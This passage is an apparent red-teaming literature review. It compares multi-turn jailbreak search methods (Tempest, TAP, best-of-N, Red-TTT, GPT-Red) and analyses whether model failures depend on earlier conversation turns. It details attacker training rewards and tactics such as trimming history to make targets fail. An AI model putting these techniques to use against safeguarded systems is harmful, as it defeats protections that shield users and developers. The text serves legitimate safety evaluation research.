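Earlier turns can also help the attacker without affecting the target. A vague hint might tell the attacker what to ask next, even if the target would answer that question just as readily in a new conversation. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) separates the two effects by keeping the attacker's later messages unchanged and measuring how much of the earlier history it can remove. TAP relies only on what the attacker learns from earlier attempts, because its target never sees them.

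### Tempest against ten restarts

The best-known evidence for conversation trees is Tempest's comparison with repeated runs of GOAT and Crescendo. The figures in brackets are the reported query counts.

| Target | Tempest | Ten GOAT conversations | Ten Crescendo conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% (44.0) | 91.6% (60) | 80.4% (60) |
| GPT-4 | 97% (48.2) | 87.9% (60) | 70.9% (60) |
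| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% (51.8) | 91.0% (60) | 77.0% (60) |

On GPT-4, Tempest appears to succeed more often than GOAT with a fifth fewer queries, but the two query counts measure different things. *Tempest* reports its count "per successful attack", so it is an average that early stopping lowers. GOAT's 60 is ten conversations times six queries, and it includes all ten conversations even if the first one succeeds. The six is also odd, since each conversation had at most five turns, so ten conversations can send the target at most 50 messages.

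The published rates allow a rough correction. A single GOAT conversation succeeded on 46.6% of goals, and ten succeeded on 87.9%. If the attacker had stopped after its first successful conversation, 46.6% of goals would have needed one conversation and another 41.3% between two and ten. The average would then be 1.5 to 5.2 conversations per success, or about 7 to 26 target queries. Counted this way, GOAT used at most about half as many queries as Tempest. It also succeeded on fewer goals, and the results don't show how many more it would have succeeded on with the queries it saved.

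Tempest's figure of 48.2 may instead overstate the number of queries sent to the target. *Tempest* counts "model queries", which could include calls to the attacker and the judge. Young's replication made over 97,000 API calls, about three for every target query. At that ratio, only about 16 of the 48.2 queries would have gone to the target. This is unlikely, because the figure for a five-turn baseline conversation is six, and a total that included the other calls would be at least ten.

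The source of the baseline results is also unclear. According to *Tempest*, Mixtral wrote the attacks for every method and a judge based on GPT-4 scored them. With 100 goals, a single run can only give whole percentages. All four baseline rates on Llama 3.1 70B are whole numbers, but seven of the eight on the GPT models are not. Pavlova and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo but not Llama 3.1 70B. Their 88% for ten GOAT conversations on GPT-4-Turbo nearly matches Tempest's 87.9% for "GPT-4". The GPT baselines may have come from those earlier experiments, which used a different attacker and a Llama judge, but averaging over repeated runs would also produce decimals.

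If the first explanation is right, Tempest and GOAT had the same attacker and judge only on Llama 3.1 70B. Tempest's tree search leads GOAT there by one goal out of 100.

Even if Tempest clearly beat independent restarts, the result wouldn't show how much branching itself helped, because Tempest's branches also share clues the target has revealed, which independent restarts can't do. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the same pool of clues to an attacker that always starts new conversations. If that attacker did as well as Tempest, the benefit would come from remembering the clues, and returning to saved conversations would add nothing.

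### Red-TTT: tree search loses to fresh samples

The strongest result against branching comes from Red-TTT, in which Hu and colleagues gave every method 120 attacker generations for each of 200 HarmBench goals. They tested three attackers built on the small model Qwen2.5 7B. One followed a plain instruction, one applied fixed rewriting steps and templates, and one had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates averaged over the three attackers.

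| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-120 | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

TAP beat PAIR's parallel chains in its original experiments, but in this comparison independent samples beat both by a wide margin. On Llama 3 8B, 120 generations of tree search did no better than a single attempt. Branching alone does not easily explain this result, because the first level of a tree already consists of several separate attempts, so some of the gap probably comes from the experimental setup.

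Hu and colleagues report the attacker's instructions for PAIR and TAP but not TAP's branching factor, width or depth. With TAP's original settings, a budget of 120 generations would run out halfway through the fifth of ten levels. The budget also includes prompts that TAP's off-topic filter deletes. If the filter removed two-thirds of the 120 prompts, TAP would have sent the target 40 queries while best-of-N sent 120.

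The small attacker may also have struggled with TAP's instructions, which are long and require it to assess the previous attempt, write a new prompt and return both in a strict format. In the paper's examples, the same base model sometimes refuses to write an attack at all under a much shorter instruction. Such a refusal wastes one sample in best-of-N, but in a tree it can become part of the history that later prompts build on. Tan and colleagues, who used a larger attacker, reported 67% for TAP on GPT-4.1 mini with only ten target queries, though with different goals and a different judge.

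The scoring probably hurt TAP as well. PAIR's judge, the only search judge that the appendix describes, rates replies from 1 to 10. The final score comes from a separate HarmBench classifier, combined with a list of refusal phrases that includes "is not" and "never". An attacker that refines its prompts is therefore optimizing for a different standard from the one used for the final score, while Best-of-N gets 120 independent attempts to meet that final standard.

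Some of best-of-N's successes are doubtful too. Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash apply a stricter rubric to the selected replies from the plain-instruction attacker. Best-of-N's success rate fell from 49.0% to 25.5% on Llama 3 8B, still far above TAP's original 7.0%. On GPT-OSS 20B it fell from 27.5% to 2.5%, below TAP's original 4.0%. They didn't re-score TAP, whose rates would presumably fall as well, so the size of best-of-N's real lead is unknown and probably varies a lot between targets.

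All of these attacks, including TAP, consist of single prompts, so none of them can gain the advantage shown in the five-step example. The experiment is good evidence that a small attacker can waste a budget by refining its own prompts, but it gives little evidence about returning to a saved conversation.

### Updating the attacker during the attack

Red-TTT's method suggests that the target's replies contained useful information that PAIR and TAP failed to exploit. Red-TTT (the "TTT" stands for test-time training) splits the 120 generations into 15 rounds of eight. After each round, it scores the eight attempts and adjusts a small set of extra weights in the attacker before generating the next eight. It resets these weights for each goal.

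The score for each attempt is

r = ρd + 2p + 0.3e

Here p is the HarmBench classifier's estimated probability that the reply does what the goal describes, and d is a rating of how convincing and specific the reply is. The factor ρ lowers d if the attacker's prompt has few words in common with the goal, and e is a small bonus for longer replies that don't refuse. This reward gives the attacker something to learn from before its first success, when a yes-or-no reward would be zero for every attempt.

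Red-TTT also changes how the attacker learns from these scores. GRPO, the method used to train DialTree's attacker, rewards every attempt that is sufficiently above average. A tester who needs only one success cares more about the best attempt, so Red-TTT uses

A_i = softmax(βr)_i − 1/n

The softmax turns the n scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger β concentrates the weight on the highest score. β rises from 0.33 in the first round to 5 in the last. If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives the last two advantages of 0.30 and 1.51, so both become more likely. In its final round, Red-TTT gives them −0.24 and 0.74, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. Red-TTT also keeps the best attempt from each round and reuses the top two in later updates, which requires no extra generations.

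In one example, none of the first 32 attempts succeeded. The next four rounds had 1, 2, 4 and 4 successes out of eight attempts each. A tree preserves progress by saving a state it can return to, whereas Red-TTT preserves it in the attacker's weights.

Red-TTT beat best-of-N in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 points. It also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the goals on which best-of-N failed. On Llama 3 8B, the unmodified plain-instruction attacker needed about 17 times as many samples to match Red-TTT. The stricter rubric cut Red-TTT's lead with the plain-instruction attacker to between 3.5 and 11 points, depending on the target.

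The comparison isn't quite equal in target queries. To calculate d, Hu and colleagues send the scoring rubric to the target model, so each attempt can take two queries instead of one. Judging by the factor of 17, best-of-N would not have caught up on Llama 3 8B with double the budget, but they ran that test on only one target.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Llama 3 8B, dropping the reuse of earlier attempts lowered the success rate from 66% to 46%, slightly below best-of-N's 49%. Using GRPO's averages and switching to 30 rounds of four each lowered it to 50%.

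### GPT-Red: feedback beats fresh samples

In July 2026, OpenAI found the opposite of the PAIR and TAP results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained mainly to find *prompt injections*, which are inputs that make a model follow instructions it should ignore. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and each defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. Training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

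GPT-Red has a tool that sends a draft attack to the target and returns what the target did. The tool can also return comments from judges and, in some settings, the probabilities the target assigned to each word. GPT-Red keeps its drafts as files, so it can branch by writing several versions of a message, testing them and continuing from the best one. But no fixed rule determines when it branches, how many versions it tries or which ones it drops.

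To measure what the tool adds, Wallace and colleagues compared it with best-of-N at the same number of target queries. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model without the usual refusal training, rather than GPT-Red, and its weights didn't change. Under best-of-N it made independent attempts, while with the tool it made them in sequence and saw the result of each. Both methods improved with more queries, but the sequential one had a higher success rate, and its lead grew with the budget.

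The tasks resemble the museum example. The target has an instruction from its developer, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker writes one lower-priority message to make the target break that instruction. A program can check whether the target failed, which avoids most of the judging problems in other studies.

The result shows that feedback can help more than fresh samples, but not that branching helped, because the sequential attacker could have revised a single draft repeatedly. It probably also used more tokens, since its context included its earlier attempts each time it wrote a new one.

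*TreeFlex* (2026) reports a similar result outside red-teaming, for research agents that navigate their own search trees. With a similar number of retrieval calls, one run of the branching agent was more accurate than repeated runs of a single-path agent. The branching agent also built larger trees for harder questions, averaging 9.1 nodes on questions where the single-path agent never found the answer and 5.8 on those where it almost always did.

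### Why the results don't contradict each other

Feedback can help or hurt. Suppose a fresh attempt has a 1% chance of success and the budget is 40 queries. Forty independent attempts succeed at least once 33% of the time. If the attacker learns enough from each reply to raise its next chance by a twentieth (from 1% to 1.05%, and so on), 40 attempts in sequence succeed 71% of the time. If the attacker instead gets stuck and writes ten near-copies of each idea, it has effectively only four independent attempts and succeeds about 4% of the time.

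In the second case, the lead over fresh samples also grows with the budget, from 2 points after ten queries to 38 after forty. Wallace and colleagues saw the same pattern. The third case resembles what happened to PAIR and TAP in the Red-TTT experiment, although nobody has checked whether their prompts were near-copies.

A stronger attacker is more likely to learn from a failed attempt. When GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 both had access to the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of queries. On ten data-theft tasks, both made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. A 7B model with a long list of past attempts in its instructions probably struggles even more than GPT-5.5 to work out what to change.

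The feedback also has to be informative. A flat refusal gives little idea of what would work better, while word probabilities can show that a refusal has become less certain. It also helps if the score used during the search agrees with the final judge. Unlike PAIR and TAP, Red-TTT could learn from the HarmBench classifier that decided the final result. When Hu and colleagues removed that classifier from Red-TTT's reward, the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 66% to 46%.

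For conversation trees, the choice between branching and restarting depends mostly on how many steps it takes to make the target fail. If the target usually fails within a turn or two, branching has little progress to save, and a few restarts may be enough, as they were for DialTree's attacker. Branching has the advantage when the target fails only after several specific steps, as in the five-step example, provided that the attacker can recognize those steps.

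### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have compared a conversation tree with independent restarts using the same attacker, judge and budget. *TRAP* (2026) includes a well-matched comparison, but its tree organizes attack strategies, not conversation states. Choosing strategies through the tree did at least as well as choosing from a flat list of the same 36 strategies on five of the six targets where any attack succeeded.

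Jao and Lampinen come closest to testing this. They used the same attacker and judge for their beam search and the Petri baseline. They matched attacker tokens and target tokens separately and cut off each Petri run at the later of the two limits, which slightly favors Petri. Even so, the tree with randomly chosen survivors beat Petri on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviors, depending on the size of the target. But each Petri run was one long audit, so the tree may have won because branching works well, or because staying with one audit for that long works badly, which restarts would also avoid.

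Their existing data might be enough for a first test. They ran ten Petri audits for each behavior and target, each with about the same number of tokens as a full beam search. A researcher could take eight of those audits, keep only the first eighth of each by token count, and record the highest judge score among the shortened audits. Together, these would use about the budget of one beam search and require no new queries to the target. The test would slightly underestimate restarts if the attacker paced its attack for a longer audit.

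A new experiment could make this comparison properly with four versions of the same attacker: a tree that keeps the best-scoring branches, a tree that keeps random ones, independent restarts, and restarts that share notes. Comparing the two trees would show how much the scores help, and comparing the two kinds of restart would show how much sharing notes helps. If the trees share no notes, comparing the random tree with the independent restarts would show whether continuing from a saved conversation helps.

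## Do the failures found by branching depend on the path?

When a conversation tree succeeds on more goals than an attacker that sends single messages, it may have found path-dependent failures or simply made more attempts. The success rate can't distinguish these explanations because, as Zhang and colleagues concluded from their budget experiments, it partly measures how much search an attack gets.

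In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, DialTree's success rate on three targets rose steadily as conversations grew from one turn to five. But a five-turn conversation also gives the target five chances to fail, so the trend doesn't show that the later messages depended on the earlier ones. This matters when choosing a method, because going back to a saved state has such a clear advantage in the five-step example only if each step requires the ones before it.

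### Taking a failure apart

Once a search has found a failure, a tester can change the conversation and see whether the target still fails. Suppose the museum's chatbot reveals the riddle's answer at turn five.

| Test | What it shows if the chatbot still fails |
|---|---|
| Replay all five messages | The failure is repeatable |
| Send only the fifth message | The failure needs none of the earlier turns |
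| Drop the first few turns | The failure needs at most the turns that remain |
| Remove or replace one turn | The failure doesn't need that turn while the others are there |
| Merge the conversation into one message | The failure doesn't need separate turns, but may need their content |

Testers need to replay a conversation unchanged before they try removing a turn, because many failures don't repeat. If the failure disappears after a turn is removed, the removal may not be the cause. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) replayed 182 conversations rated unsafe, using the same user messages and new replies from the target. The judges used to build the dataset rated the new final reply unsafe in 99 cases, and another judge did so in 51. Some of the original failures may also have been false alarms, since only 117 of the 182 conversations were judged unsafe or partially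 unsafe by both human annotators.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained a model to find the user's words that contributed most to a failure. Deleting the top 15% of words made 84.3% of the repeatable failures safe, more than deleting the same number of random words. But the deleted words could come from the last message or earlier ones, so this doesn't measure path dependence.

Because replies vary, a tester needs failure rates rather than single outcomes. Suppose the chatbot fails in 16 of 20 replays of a five-turn conversation and in none of 20 attempts with the last message alone. The history clearly raises the failure rate, but the true rate without it could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the last message alone would take about seven queries per failure, while the full conversation takes about six (five turns divided by 80%). History can therefore make a failure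 almost six times as likely without reducing the number of queries much.

Removing one turn at a time can also misjudge each turn's responsibility when turns interact, a problem *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes for AI agents. Suppose the riddle chatbot fails only after both a chat about riddles and an agreement to play a game. Removing either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. If either one is enough to cause the failure, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. *Causal Agent Replay* instead uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. When a failure needs two steps jointly, each gets half the responsibility. In a five-turn conversation, the four turns before the last form 16 combinations, each of which needs several replays.

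The target's earlier replies are also part of the history. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied the effect of such replies on ordinary tasks such as coding and math, using 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with a neutral acknowledgement and had the model answer the remaining user messages again.

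Most replacements (57.6%) left the result unchanged, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one replacement that improved it. Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements could be luck. In a separate test, they replaced all the earlier replies, once with short text and once with text of the original length. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.069 with the short text and 0.068 with the longer text, so shortening the history doesn't explain the improvement.

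### How many of the last messages are enough?

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* has the most direct measurements for red-teaming. It takes a conversation that reached a certain score at turn j, keeps only the attacker's last k messages, and sends them unchanged in a new conversation. The target writes new replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest k that recovers the original score:

H = min { k : ṽ_k ≥ v_j − ε }

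Here v_j is the original score, ṽ_k is the score after replaying the last k messages, and ε is a small tolerance. The *effective-horizon ratio* is H/j. A ratio of 1 means the failure needed every message.

In one five-turn example, the last message alone scored 4 on a five-point scale, and the last two together scored 5, the same as the original conversation. The effective horizon is therefore 2 turns, and its ratio to the conversation's length is 0.4.

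The main experiment used two attackers on 200 goals, with conversations of up to five turns. X-Teaming attacked Llama 3.3 70B, and TROJail, the trained attacker from Xiong and colleagues, attacked Llama 3.1 8B. For successful two-turn conversations, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn ratio can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases with X-Teaming and 64% with TROJail. For longer conversations, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6.

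X-Teaming produced few successful five-turn conversations, so the experiment was repeated with 1,500 goals. The 111 successes needed an average of about 2.6 of their five messages, a ratio of 0.512. Unsuccessful attacks did not need their full history either. Among those that peaked at a score of 4, the ratio at the peak fell from 0.729 when the peak came at turn two to 0.533 when it came at turn five.

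These results suggest that the failures depend partly on the path, but that many of the messages were redundant. The five-turn successes needed an average of 2.6 messages, so at least 39% of them must have needed more than the last message. But they seldom seem to have needed the whole conversation.

The exact ratio is less certain because the method appears to replay each length only once. If history made no difference and the last message worked 20% of the time, a tester who tried one message, then two, and so on up to five would sometimes succeed only at the third or fourth try by chance. The average ratio among the conversations that succeeded at some length would be 0.51, the same as the one observed. About a third of the conversations would also fail at every length, but the published averages don't show how often that happened. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* suggests repeated replays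 as an improvement.

### Which turns contribute to success?

*Not All Turns Matter* removes one earlier exchange at a time, keeps the rest of the conversation, and has the target answer the last message again. The removed turn counts as "attack-critical" if the new reply is safe, and as redundant otherwise. Unlike dropping the opening turns, this can show whether a turn in the middle is unnecessary.

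In successful attacks, 47.1% of the turns tested were critical and the rest were redundant. In failed attacks, removing a turn produced a success 5.9% of the time, so a single bad turn rarely kept the last message from working.

The test can miss a turn's influence because the later messages and replies stay in place. If the chatbot gives a hint at turn two and repeats it at turn four, removing turn two leaves the hint in the conversation. The test can also exaggerate a turn's influence, since one changed reply is enough for a turn to count as critical. The target ran at temperature zero, which limits random changes but doesn't rule them out. *Not All Turns Matter* calls the method an approximate proxy for a turn's contribution, partly because turns interact.

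The measurements were still useful for training an attacker, called TRACE (unrelated to the defense of the same name). A turn's credit is

c_t = r(y_T) − r(y′_T)

where r is the harmfulness score, y_T is the original final reply, and y′_T is the final reply without turn t. Instead of giving every turn the same signal, as GRPO does, TRACE redistributes 40% of it among the earlier turns according to their credit. If only one of four earlier turns mattered, its signal would be about 1.8 times the usual strength, and the other three would each get about 0.7 times.

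This change raised the average success rate across three targets and three sets of goals from 72.4% to 77.5%. Additional penalties for refusals and for unhelpful turns in failed attacks raised it to 85.0%.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* made a similar change to TROJail's training, reducing the signal for all messages before the effective horizon to 10–30% of its usual strength. With the best setting for each of three targets, the success rate within three attempts rose by an average of 6.9 points, and it rose on all nine combinations of target and test set. Removing that signal entirely raised the success rate on five combinations and lowered it on four, which suggests that the attacker still learned something from the early messages.

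The best setting differed between targets. A signal of 10% raised the HarmBench success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 85.8% to 95.3%. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the rate from 90.5% to 85.7%, and a signal of 30% worked best. The results appear to come from one trained attacker per setting, so the best of the three settings may partly reflect a lucky training run. Testing the same attackers on two more sets of goals doesn't rule this out.

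### Do defenses need the whole history?

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* also tested TurnGate, a defense that decides at each turn whether to let the conversation continue. TurnGate normally learns each decision from the rewards at that turn and all later turns. The paper compared the original with versions trained on rewards from no more than K turns ahead, with K from 0 to 6.

At TurnGate's usual blocking threshold, versions trained with longer reward windows generally did better. When each version got its own threshold, chosen on separate data, the difference almost vanished. The F1 score, which here combines accuracy on harmful and harmless conversations, ranged from 0.659 to 0.664. The version that learned only from the current turn's reward scored 0.661.

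The paper infers that a defense can learn when to block without passing rewards back through the whole conversation. The defense may still need the early turns, because every version read the entire conversation up to that point. The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and one random seed.

### Longer conversations and merged ones

*MultiBreak*, which contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, provides strong evidence that multi-turn attacks can outperform single messages. Six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points for the kinds of request that succeeded least often as single messages. The advantage over single messages also grew with the number of turns across the whole benchmark.

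This comparison changes more than the number of turns. One model wrote the single messages, and other models, trained for the benchmark, wrote the conversations. *MultiBreak* also kept only conversations that had already worked on a group of target models. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-message rates also tends to exaggerate the gain, because some of those rates were probably low by chance. A better test would send the last message of each script alone, which would take only one query per attempt because the messages are fixed in advance.

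Other evidence suggests that failures may not depend on the path. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) merged successful conversations by human testers into single messages and sent them to four models. The merged messages often worked as well as the original conversations or better, with success rates up to 17.5 percentage points higher.

Part of this gain may also come from extra attempts. Ha and colleagues made three merged versions of each conversation and took the highest score, while the original got one attempt. If each version had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 87.5% of the time. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that many failures don't need separate turns than it does that merged messages work better.

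A merged message can still contain the history that matters. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five successful Crescendo conversations with two versions of Llama 3 8B. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation they included. They then applied a classifier to the target's internal activations to estimate how much of the reply the target represented as harmful.

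The classifier usually marked much more of the reply as harmful when the context included only the last exchange than when it included the last two, and the share tended to fall further as more turns were added. Putting the whole history into a single message gave nearly the same result as separate turns, and the target generally still failed. In these five conversations, the earlier content seems to have mattered, but dividing it into turns made almost no difference. The experiment measured how the target represented a given reply, but did not measure how likely the target was to write it.

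Repeated attempts may explain some of the remaining advantage of multi-turn attacks. *Not All Turns Matter* cites a 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues, who argued that a multi-turn attack that makes its request directly often gains about as much as sending single messages repeatedly.

### History for finding a failure and history for causing it

An attacker may need earlier turns to find a message that makes the target fail, even if the message would work without them. A hint that the riddle's answer burns may lead the visitor to ask about a candle, but if that question works just as often in a new conversation, the failure doesn't depend on the path. In the hot-and-cold example, the chatbot confirms the answer only because it has agreed to play, so the failure does depend on the path.

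Distinguishing what it takes to find a failure from what it takes to reproduce it resolves part of the dispute. An attacker that reads replies can do much better over several turns than with a single message, even when the messages it finds work with little or no history. Merging and shortening start from a conversation already found, so they test only what is needed to reproduce the failure. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* makes the same point about its own results.

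The distinction also affects how a search should continue after a failed attempt. In another experiment from that paper, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker each had five turns on 159 HarmBench goals, and unsuccessful attacks then got up to five more. The table shows how many points the extra turns added to the success rate, averaged over six targets.

| Where the attack continued | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
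|---|---|---|
| End of the failed conversation | +8.8 | +14.2 |
| Highest-scoring turn, with its full history | +10.5 | +14.2 |
| Highest-scoring turn, with the shortest sufficient history | +17.4 | +19.2 |

A tree search that returns to its best saved state does roughly what the second row describes. That alone helped very little, but shortening the history helped both attackers, possibly because the removed turns had made the target more cautious.

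Finding the shortest history takes extra queries, but with X-Teaming the attacks then ended sooner, so the total was 16.3 target queries per goal, compared with 16.6 for the full history. With ActorBreaker the total rose from 6.1 to 8.6, so extra attempts may explain some of that gain. The experiment saved only one state per attack and didn't compare the results with independent restarts, so it doesn't show how a full tree would perform.

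### How deep does the tree need to be?

If two or three messages are enough to cause most failures, a shallow tree could in principle find them. With four options per turn, a five-turn tree contains 16 times as many conversations as a three-turn tree. But the attacker has to generate the right messages, and it may do so only after receiving the target's replies to other messages. A tester could use longer conversations to gather information about the target, then use it in new, shorter ones. This would also reduce the harm from short-sighted pruning, because information from a dropped branch would remain available.

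Experiments that limit the number of turns also suggest that extra depth soon stops helping. TRACE's success rate on GPT-OSS 20B passed 80% within four turns and then leveled off. However, both TRACE and the effective-horizon experiments mostly used conversations of up to five turns. Their results can't rule out failures that need ten particular turns, which are the failures a deep tree would be most useful for finding.

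No published tree-search study seems to have run these tests on the failures it found. MUSE sent each original goal alone, but that is a different message from the one that finally worked. LLaVAShield removed the images, but not the earlier turns, when it resent the messages from its search. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* mentions adaptive tree search as a case where early turns may matter for discovery, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest studying Tempest in future work.

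A full set of replays for a five-turn failure, with 20 at every length from one to five messages, would take 300 target queries, compared with 57 for the five-turn beam search in the earlier examples. But a tree already stores the conversation state before the failure, including the target's replies. A tester can resend the last message 20 times from that state and 20 times in new conversations, for a total of 40 queries. Comparing the two failure rates would show whether the failure depends on the earlier turns, but not which of those turns matter.
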